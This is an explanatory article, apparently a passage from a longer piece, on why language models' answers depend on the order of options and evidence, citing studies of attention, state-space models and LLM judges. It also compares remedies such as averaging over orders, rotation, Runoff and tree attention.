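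Position also enters the calculation directly. Attention by itself has no measure of distance, so developers add a positional encoding. A common kind, rotary encoding (RoPE), rotates the vectors that attention compares, and the angle depends on each token's position. How strongly two tokens match then depends partly on how far apart they are, and the job listed second is closer to the question than the job listed first. A model can learn to give the same recommendation in either order, but the design doesn't guarantee it.

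Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, measured how much one-directional reading can lower accuracy. They gave 21 models multiple-choice questions about a short passage. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came last, about the same as with no passage. Older models such as BERT, in which each token can draw on text on both sides, showed almost no difference between the two orders.

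Unfamiliarity with the second format explains little of the gap, since five solved examples in that format raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. Changing the models' internal processing had larger effects. When Ok and Lee put the passage first but blocked the options from drawing on it, accuracy fell to 42.5%. When they put the passage last but replaced the options' hidden states with those from the passage-first order, accuracy rose by 6 points.

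Step-by-step reasoning roughly halved the gap, from 14.7 points to 7.5. A model writes its reasoning after the whole prompt, so the reasoning can draw on both the passage and the options. This may help explain why written reasoning narrowed the accuracy spread of most models in the tests that shuffled exam options. But Ok and Lee moved the passage, not the options, so their figures don't estimate the effect of option order.

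### Why both ends of a prompt gain influence

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, worked out what the causal mask does over many layers. A three-token prompt illustrates their argument, with each token drawing equally on itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the first token makes up all of its own hidden state, half of the second token's and a third of the third's. In the next layer, the third token draws equally on these three states, so the first token's share of the third token's state rises to 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3, or about 61%.

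Wu and colleagues prove that in a network made only of attention layers with bounded weights, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, regardless of the text. Real models don't behave this way, so the theory did not match observation.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) address this gap in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* by including residual connections, which carry each token's own state from one layer to the next and add the result of attention to it. The last row of the table repeats the three-token example with half of each update coming from the token's own state.

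| Share of the third token's state | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of attention | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Three layers | 79% | 18% | 4% |
| Two layers with residual connections | 32% | 24% | 44% |

With residual connections, the middle token has the least influence. Positional encodings that favour nearby tokens further increase the influence of tokens at the end. Herasimchyk and colleagues compared these predictions with the influence of each token in trained models, over 30 combinations of model and dataset. Their theory's average distance from the measurements was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the theory without residual connections.

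Some of this pattern exists before training. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) built a 24-layer network of the Qwen2 design with random weights and found that its output already depended most on the two ends of the input. Removing RoPE, the network's position encoding, made almost no difference. A trained version kept the broad U shape but also had sharp peaks where one document ended and another began, so training also makes influence depend on content. Chowdhury stresses that influence here means how much a small change in the input would change the output, which differs from how accurately a model retrieves information.

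### What training contributes

Wu and colleagues also trained small attention networks to find a matching item among eight. When the right item was equally likely to be in any position, deeper networks favoured early items more, whichever positional encoding they used. RoPE and a stronger distance penalty both reduced this bias. Accuracy was U-shaped only when the right item in the training data was always first or last and the network had a positional encoding. So a design that gives both ends of the input more influence does not necessarily make a model worse at using the middle.

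Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, separated the effects of design and training more fully. They trained models from scratch on two memory tests borrowed from psychology, using lists of 64 random nouns. In free recall, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. In running span, it had to repeat only the last one to seven nouns. The models saw no ordinary text, so they couldn't have picked up from human writing a habit of putting important things first or last.

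A small Llama model and two sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned free recall almost perfectly. They tended to start from the beginning of the list, even though the correct answers in training were in random order. Models trained on running span recalled the most recent items best, as that task required. After training on both tasks together, the GPT-2 models recalled the beginning and end of the list better than the middle. The Llama model still recalled nearly everything but tended to start from either end.

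Salvatore and colleagues also tested free recall in two other designs. A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and keeps a running summary, showed strong primacy. T5, which reads the list in both directions, recalled all positions about equally well and was about equally likely to start recalling from any of them. They conclude that primacy arose from one-directional processing combined with a task in which the whole list mattered, whereas recency followed the demands of the training data. T5 and GPT-2 also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading direction.

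In many transformers, the first token is an attention sink, which attracts a large share of the attention even if it means little. In the same study, disrupting the layers with strong sinks removed primacy and worsened free recall but had no significant effect on running span. Primacy and recency therefore seem to depend on partly separate parts of the model.

### Models without attention

Order effects don't require attention, since they also appear in state-space models. These models read text in sequence and compress it into a fixed-size memory, which they update with every token. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model, Falcon Mamba 7B, by giving it lists of short facts such as "Mike likes Sara" and then asking about one of them. The model recalled the first and last facts better than those in the middle.

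Recency occurs because each update weakens what the memory already holds. Inserting random words before the question reduced recall, especially of the latest facts. Primacy depended on a small set of channels (separate tracks within the memory) that kept early information for a long time. Disabling them sharply reduced recall of the first fact, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen channels had little effect.

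Morita (2025), in *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, found primacy without recency in an earlier state-space model called S4. The model read a list of up to 256 different numbers and was tested on whether it could recognise which numbers in a second series had been on the list. It was most accurate for the numbers that came earliest in the list. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, was equally accurate across the whole list. Salvatore and colleagues' recurrent network, by contrast, showed strong primacy, so one-directional reading doesn't always produce primacy. The tasks also differed, since Morita tested recognition of individual numbers and Salvatore and colleagues tested repetition of a list.

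Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested seven larger models on prompts of random tokens in which one token was repeated at intervals. They measured how strongly each model predicted each of the tokens that had followed the repeated one earlier in the prompt. Averaging over 5,000 prompts left position as the only systematic difference between these tokens. Mistral, a transformer, favoured tokens that came later in the prompt, and the state-space model Falcon3-Mamba favoured earlier ones. Gemma's preference moved from the middle towards the end as the number of repetitions increased. The four transformers did not differ consistently from the three state-space or recurrent models, so a model's architecture alone is not enough to predict the direction of its order effects.

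### Overlooking the middle and preferring a position

Much of this research tries to explain why models fail to use information in the middle of a long text, a problem known as "lost in the middle". Preferring an option because of its position is a different problem. Two short job descriptions don't make a long text, and a model can usually repeat both. Ok and Lee tested whether models could repeat the options in their experiment. With the passage last, the models did so at least as accurately as in the other order, but they answered far fewer questions correctly.

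If the first option has extra influence on the answer, its faults count for more as well as its strengths, so the extra influence can help or hurt it. This could explain why the models that Yin and colleagues tested preferred the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones. If the first and last options both had extra influence, the middle one of three poor options should do best. It sometimes did, but sometimes the models preferred the last one. Because of this, and because Yin and colleagues measured only choices, the explanation is speculative.

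Removing the causal mask so that a model can process text in both directions wouldn't necessarily remove position bias either. Reward models score answers, often to guide the training of other models, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in every one it tested. DeBERTa, which processes text in both directions, had an extreme bias towards the last option, whereas the others favoured the first option over the last.

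### Predicting a flip from hidden states

A model's hidden states might contain a signal that its answer depends on order, even if the causes of order effects remain partly unclear. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, looked for this signal in four small open models acting as judges. Each judge compared 534 pairs of answers from JudgeBench in both orders. It reasoned briefly, stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and then gave its verdict as a single token.

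Swapping the two answers flipped the verdict on 31.5% to 50.4% of the pairs. To check for random variation, Shaik and colleagues repeated 100 pairs in the same order, and no judge changed a verdict. Swapping the answers in those 100 pairs changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, so random variation can't explain the flips. A slight rewording might have changed some of the same verdicts, so the control doesn't show that order is the only change that matters.

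Shaik and colleagues then recorded each judge's hidden state just before its verdict in the first order, and trained a linear probe on these states to predict whether the verdict would flip in the second order. They used the second order only to label which verdicts had flipped. They tested the probe on questions held out from training.

For comparison, they built a baseline from information available without hidden states. It combined the judge's stated confidence, the gap between the judge's scores for the two possible verdicts, the difference in length between the answers, and which answer the judge chose. Knowing which answer it chose is useful because a verdict is more likely to stay the same when the answers are swapped if it went against the judge's usual preference for the first or second position. For example, a judge that tends to favour the first answer but picks the second will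 probably pick the same answer again when that answer comes first.

| Judge | Flip rate | Verdicts changed by swapping 100 pairs | Baseline AUROC | Probe AUROC | Probe AUROC on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 47 | 0.578 | 0.640 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 19 | 0.668 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 30 | 0.776 | 0.850 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 43 | 0.508 | 0.621 | 0.734 |

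The probe beat the baseline for every judge, by 0.062 to 0.113. Its lead grew to between 0.108 and 0.126 when Shaik and colleagues compared only pairs on which the judge had chosen the same answer, so the probe was detecting more than the judge's choice. The last column comes from 1,802 comparisons in another dataset, MT-Bench. The probe worked there without further training, although flips were less common.

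For Llama-3.1-8B, the baseline was barely better than chance. The judge's stated confidence gave users almost no warning, even combined with the other signs, while its hidden states gave a weak one. Qwen3-8B's hidden states were much more informative, but its baseline was also fairly good. Asking for confidence before the verdict may have made the stated numbers less useful.

A low risk of flipping is only weak evidence that a verdict is right. On pairs where the verdict stayed the same in both orders, the judges' first verdicts matched the answer key only 60% to 69% of the time. On pairs where it flipped, they matched 47% to 51% of the time. This is close to the average across the two orders, which must be 50% because exactly one of the two verdicts matches the key.

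All four judges were small, and the Qwen3 models ran with thinking mode off. The analysis left out 86 of the 620 available pairs because at least one judge failed to give a usable answer in one of the orders. Shaik and colleagues did not test how many second calls the probe could save.

### Whether the model uses the signal

Researchers can use the probe to decode some of the risk of a flip from a judge's hidden state, but this doesn't show that the judge uses this information or could report it. The researchers supplied the labels by running both orders, and the probe learned which combination of numbers in the hidden state went with a flip. That combination might reflect something simpler, such as how hard the comparison is.

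Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, distinguish three claims about information inside a judge: that researchers can decode it, that changing it changes the verdict, and that the judge actually relied on it. A probe tests only the first. To test the second, they altered the internal processing of 41 judges as they ran. They ranked attention heads, which are units that each perform attention separately within a layer, by their role in position bias and then disabled a few. This reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% when they disabled random heads. Disabling heads selected on one dataset also reduced the bias by 51% on others.

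Those results show that some of the mechanism behind position bias is concentrated in a small part of the model. They don't show that the judges use a signal of their own fragility, and Shaik and colleagues did not try changing the signal their probe found. Even information that looks directly relevant may be only part of the cause. In *One Bias After Another*, an attempt to remove position information that probes had located in reward models reduced the bias in many cases but not all.

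Hidden states may also add less information than a probe's score suggests. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) tested how a model responds to irrelevant details in physics problems, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. On half of 140 sets of problems, changing only such a detail lowered Qwen2.5-7B's probability for the correct answer by at least 39%. A probe predicted which sets would be affected with an AUROC of 0.760. A predictor based on how widely the model spread its next-token probabilities reached 0.727, and the study could not reliably show that the probe was better. Shaik and colleagues also acknowledge that better measures of uncertainty or difficulty might change how their probe compares with information from outside the hidden states.

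A probe for flips also predicts something different from Xi and colleagues' probe, which estimates whether an answer is correct. Their probe still gave an average score of 71% on training questions that the model never answered correctly. An accurate flip probe should give a low risk when a model always gives the same wrong answer. It is unknown whether a judge could learn to report its risk of flipping, as Xi and colleagues' retrained model learned to report its probe's scores. Shaik and colleagues asked their judges how confident they were, but not whether they would choose the same answer if the order changed.

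## What reduces order effects, and at what cost

Users don't need access to a model's hidden states to check whether its recommendation depends on order. With two options, they can ask in both orders:

1. List the options by name, not by letter, and ask for a recommendation.
2. Start a new conversation, so that the model can't see its earlier answer, and send the same text with the two options swapped.
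3. Compare which option each answer recommends, ignoring where it stood in the list.
4. If the answers match, accept the recommendation. If they differ, treat the choice as a close call.

Asking the same question again in a second order takes one extra call. If the answers match, that shows only that the model didn't change its answer between those two orders, and it may still be wrong in both.

Averaging the probabilities from the two orders is more informative. In the job example, the model gave A an 88% chance of being the better job in one order and 14% in the other. The average is 51%, so the two confident answers combine into a near tie. If the model had given A 88% and 80%, the average would be 84%. When the answer flips, each option has a probability of 50% or less in one of the orders, so its average can't be higher than 75%.

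### Whether averaging hides a preference

Yin and colleagues doubt that averaging is enough, because a model that always picks the first option gives both options the same score. They suggest asking many times in both orders at a higher temperature, which can reveal a fragile preference. They also suggest treating a strong position bias as a reason for human review.

Their objection applies mainly to averaging choices. Suppose a model gives A 90% when A comes first and 30% when B comes first. It favors the first option both times, so the two choices tie, but A's average probability is 60%. At a temperature of 1, repeated one-token answers, split evenly between the two orders, would approach the same 60%, because the model picks each answer about as often as its token probability implies. If the system returns token probabilities, averaging them can therefore show the same preference with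 two calls.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) tested averaging choices over both orders. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, which averaging counts as a tie. Across a wide range of models, a system of values for the outcomes fitted the choices much better with averaging. The researchers concluded that models use position to express indifference. This is good evidence that averaging is better than relying on one order, but some ties can still hide a preference, as eight of the twelve colour pairs did in the experiment by Yin and colleagues.

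### More than two options

Four options have 24 possible orders. Averaging the model's answers over all 24 removes any effect of the original order, provided the model gives the same answer to identical prompts. Rotation uses only four orders (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC) and puts each option in each position once.

| Orders averaged | Calls for 4 options | Calls for 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible order | 24 | 3,628,800 |
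| Rotation | 4 | 10 |
| One order and its reverse | 2 | 2 |
| Eight random orders | 8 | 8 |

Rotation doesn't balance which options come before which. A comes before B in three of the four orders above, and immediately before it in all three. If the model judges B by comparison with the option just before it, rotation won't cancel that effect.

Khan and colleagues tested rotating the answer options with two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, on 1,200 exam questions. Averaging over four rotations raised the larger model's accuracy from 67.4% to 71.2%, and most of the gain came from adding a second order. Without averaging, the larger model's answer changed between two orders on 28% of questions. The average over four rotations of the original list and the average over four rotations of the reversed list still disagreed on 15%.

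Averaging also made the confidence more accurate. With one order, Qwen3-1.7B's average token probability for its chosen answer was 91%, 24 points above its accuracy. With four, it was 80%, about 8 points above its accuracy. Confidence fell because the model often favored different answers in different orders. Averaging only slightly improved how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, raising the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.80.

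### Extra orders or more precise numbers

People who run a model on their own computer can also save resources by storing its parameters less precisely, in fewer bits. Khan and colleagues compared the two uses of a fixed budget, which they measured as the parameter data the computer reads for each question. One pass at 16 bits counts as 1.

| Precision and orders | Cost | Accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B | Accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B |
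|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, one order | 1.00 | 49.4% | 67.4% |
| 6 bits, one order | 0.39 | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| 6 bits, two orders | 0.78 | 53.6% | 70.6% |
| 6 bits, four orders | 1.56 | 55.9% | 72.0% |
| 4 bits, four orders | 1.06 | 47.8% | 66.8% |

Lowering precision to 6 bits did not measurably reduce accuracy, so averaging over two orders at 6 bits took less compute and was more accurate than using one order at 16 bits. At 4 bits, the models lost so much accuracy that averaging over four orders only brought them back to about the level of one order at 16 bits. At 3 bits, they were close to guessing, and averaging barely helped.

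The 4-bit version of Qwen3-0.6B shows why averaging across rotations helps a damaged model. When asked what would be most useful at home during a power failure, it chose option A in all four rotations. Each answer was option A once, so the bias towards A helped each answer once. The right answer, flashlights and extra batteries, still had the highest average probability, at 38% compared with 24% for the next answer.

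These results come from small models and the simplest rounding method. A computer that processes all four orders together needs to read the parameters only once, so by this measure the extra orders would add nothing.

### What averaging leaves behind

If a model has learned something false, it can give the same wrong answer in every order, and averaging won't correct it. Averaging can also make errors more consistent. Ok and colleagues combined each order with its reverse by multiplying the two probabilities for each option. In 41 open models, this removed about a third of the flips and raised accuracy by 2.8 points. But the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points, which means many of the answers that stopped flipping were wrong.

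Reversing the list also leaves some position effects in place. With four options, reversal moves the first option to fourth place and the second to third. If a model favours options more the nearer they are to the top, the two orders cancel that bias. If it favours both ends over the middle, an option at either end stays at an end in both orders and keeps its advantage. A full rotation would put every option in the middle at some point.

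A remedy that needs less compute is to estimate how much a model favours each letter and divide its probabilities by that estimate. Ok and colleagues found that one such correction cut the average accuracy spread from 16.7 to 9.6 points but didn't reduce flips. A single correction for all questions can't remove a bias that varies from question to question.

### Scoring each option separately

The order of a list can't affect a model that judges one option at a time. *Consider, Then Choose* uses this to find out when reordering a list changes a model's choice. The researchers asked models a yes/no question about each option alone and converted the answers into a probability for every option. They compared these probabilities with the models' choices from full lists, before and after shuffling.

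In one test, Qwen3-8B sorted bank customers' requests into categories. Shuffling the categories changed 4.7% of its answers when there were two and 17.0% when there were twenty. Averaging over rotations of the list reduced these rates to 0.3% and 10.3%. The decision models in Joy's study did not flip steadily more often on longer lists, but those lists covered different subjects. In the Qwen3-8B test only the number of categories changed, so it is better evidence that longer lists cause more flips.

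In more than 90% of Qwen3-8B's flips on this task, at least one of the two answers was among the three options with the highest separate scores. Across this task and another with twenty options, the model flipped 7% of the time when the top separate score was at least 99.9%, and more than a third of the time when it was below 80%. Its average confidence in the answer it chose from the list varied little, from 93% to 99.5%, so it gave much less warning of a flip than the separate scores did.

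As the number of options grew from two to twenty, the share of questions with a top separate score below 90% rose from 7% to 24%, which helps explain why flips increased. The order of the weaker options also mattered. Rearranging only the options outside the top three changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers, while rearranging only the top three changed 14.0%.

The researchers' method, Runoff, therefore drops the weak options before comparing the rest. It keeps options from the highest score down until they hold at least 99% of the probability, and it always keeps at least three. It then ranks these finalists by their separate scores, compares them in every rotation of that ranking and averages the results. It doesn't use the user's original order. The table gives averages over five datasets.

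| Model | Accuracy: one order | Accuracy: rotation | Accuracy: Runoff | Flips: one order | Flips: rotation | Flips: Runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 66.8% | 65.8% | 22.8% | 11.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 73.0% | 73.8% | 72.2% | 14.4% | 7.1% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna, as a decision model | 75.4% | 77.2% | 77.0% | 13.2% | 6.6% | 0% |
| Jev | 80.6% | 81.5% | 81.5% | 5.3% | 2.2% | 0.9% |

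Jev's remaining flips come from the model itself, which can return different probabilities for identical requests.

Runoff saves the most computation on long lists. With 20 options and four finalists, the model processes 20 + 4 × 4 = 36 option descriptions, compared with 20 × 20 = 400 for a full rotation. On the bank requests, Qwen3-8B took 77 milliseconds per question with Runoff and 308 with rotation. With three to six options, Runoff was slightly slower than rotation.

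Runoff can also lose accuracy when its first stage drops the right answer. On the harder exam MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 12B scored 57.0% with Runoff and 60.1% with rotation. Separate scoring alone was less accurate than Runoff, averaging 63.3% compared with 69.0% across the two open models and all five datasets, because some options are hard to judge without seeing the alternatives.

Showing the finalists only once, always ranked by their separate scores, also eliminated flips, but accuracy was 67.3%, probably because the model's position bias always helped the same finalist. Always listing options alphabetically likewise makes the answer repeatable without removing the bias.

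### Removing order from the computation

Small flip rates matter more when software makes many decisions in a row. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, tested ten decision models on web tasks that require choosing an item on a page at each step. By the tenth step, the most stable model had taken a different path in 46.6% of comparisons between two orders, and each of the other nine had done so in more than 50%. If the risk were the same at every step, a flip rate of about 6% per step would produce the 46.6% figure, because the chance of ten steps without a flip would be 0.94^10, or about 54%.

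Liu and colleagues then applied eight remedies to a decision model with 1.7 billion parameters. The table shows the main results across seven datasets. The speeds are for MMLU-Pro questions run on one graphics card.

| Method | Average accuracy | Right in every order tested | Questions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 67.9% | 57.5% | 41.8 |
| Two random orders | 68.3% | 61.3% | 23.7 |
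| Four random orders | 68.5% | 63.5% | 14.0 |
| Eight random orders | 68.7% | 65.2% | 8.5 |
| Shortlist, then rotation (Runoff) | 68.5% | 68.5% | 4.8 |
| Separate encoding | 60.5% | 60.5% | 14.4 |
| Tree attention, with training | 67.9% | 67.9% | 44.3 |

Each doubling of the number of random orders removed about 30% of the remaining gap between the two accuracy columns, but also took more compute. Rotation was no more efficient. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options, a full rotation left a gap of 8.7 points, while eight random orders left 7.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that rotation leaves some bias because the options stay in the same relative order.

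Separate encoding isolates the options more than Runoff's first stage does, because the model processes each option without seeing even the question. The method did especially badly on questions such as "which of these is not...", with 44.4% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for the model without a remedy.

With tree attention, the model processes each option using the question but not the other options, and gives every option the same starting position. Only the final step, which produces the answer, uses all the options. Reordering the options therefore doesn't change the calculation. Training the model with tree attention kept its average accuracy at 67.9% and its speed about the same. Adding tree attention afterwards, without further training, lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points.

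For decision models, this looks like the best remedy in the comparison, but it requires control of the model's internal processing. Liu and colleagues tested it only in their own models, which have 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They did not test models that write out their reasoning, and such models could still compare the options in an arbitrary order.

Other changes to the model reduced order effects less. Training on a new random order in each pass through the data narrowed the gap by less than a point. *One Bias After Another* removed position information from five reward models, which significantly reduced the bias in only three and lowered average accuracy on a general test from 70.1% to 69.3%.

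### What users can do about option order

Someone using an ordinary chatbot can still ask in both orders and, for three or four options, use a full rotation. Asking for a probability for every option makes the answers easy to average. With twenty flats or suppliers, a full rotation takes 20 calls, each comparing all twenty. A user could copy Runoff by asking about each one in a separate conversation and then comparing the best three in three rotations. That takes 23 calls, but each covers at most three options. Asking for a shortlist from the full list would be quicker, but the original order could affect which options are chosen.

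Changing the prompt takes less compute but is less reliable. Telling shopping agents to ignore position made little difference, and none of the revised prompts in the criminal cases removed the order effect. Thinking mode can help, but it doesn't guarantee the same answer in every order.

If a model recommends a different option when the order changes, that may be reason enough to pick either option when the stakes are low. When the choice is expensive or irreversible, it is a reason to look for new information, because trying more orders only gives a more precise estimate of which option the model tends to recommend.

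### What users can do about evidence order

Evidence usually has more parts than a list of options. Six documents can be arranged in 720 orders, and ten in more than 3.6 million. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) tried six orders per question on 18 models that accept both text and images. When they reordered short passages of evidence, at least one answer differed on 13% of questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 23% for GPT-5.5 and 24% for Claude Opus 4.7. Some of these differences may be random, and on questions with written answers, some may be only differences in wording.

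On a set of medical questions, testing three orders revealed most of the flips that testing six did, with half as many runs. A user could therefore reasonably try the original order, its reverse and one mixed order. Paruchuri and colleagues also tested changes to the prompt on Gemini models and found that improvements on text did not carry over to images.

Reordering can make text unnatural or change its meaning. A reply makes little sense before the claim it answers, and "the second test" may refer to a different test after a shuffle. Paruchuri and colleagues had to exclude 52 of the 70 questions in one image dataset because those questions referred to an image by its position. Users can avoid these problems by moving whole blocks, keeping events within each block in chronological order, and replacing phrases such as "the report above" with names and dates.

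The simplest test in a dispute is to ask the model twice, keeping each side's case in one block and switching which side comes last. Each prompt should include both cases and request only one final judgment, because in the criminal cases, asking for a rating halfway through enlarged the order effect in both models.

Averaging the two final probabilities reduces the influence of order but can't correct a model that misjudges the evidence. In the belief-adjustment example with equal sensitivity to good and bad news, the average is 50%, matching Bayes' rule. Halving the sensitivity to good news lowers the average to 35%, so the bias against good news remains after averaging.

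Separate scoring is also harder for evidence than for options, because the user has to combine the facts. A user could ask how much more likely each fact would be if the claim were true than if it were false, then multiply the answers. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, but it is valid only if each fact adds independent information. If two witnesses repeat the same rumour, for example, multiplying would count the rumour twice.

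Developers can also train a model to be less sensitive to evidence order, as Chu, Wang and colleagues propose in *Towards Order Fairness*. They point out that searching for a good arrangement of the material adds to the cost of using the model and leaves its underlying bias in place. A user without an answer key also can't tell which order is best. If a model gives a probability of 40% in one order and 65% in another, reporting that range is more honest than choosing one number.
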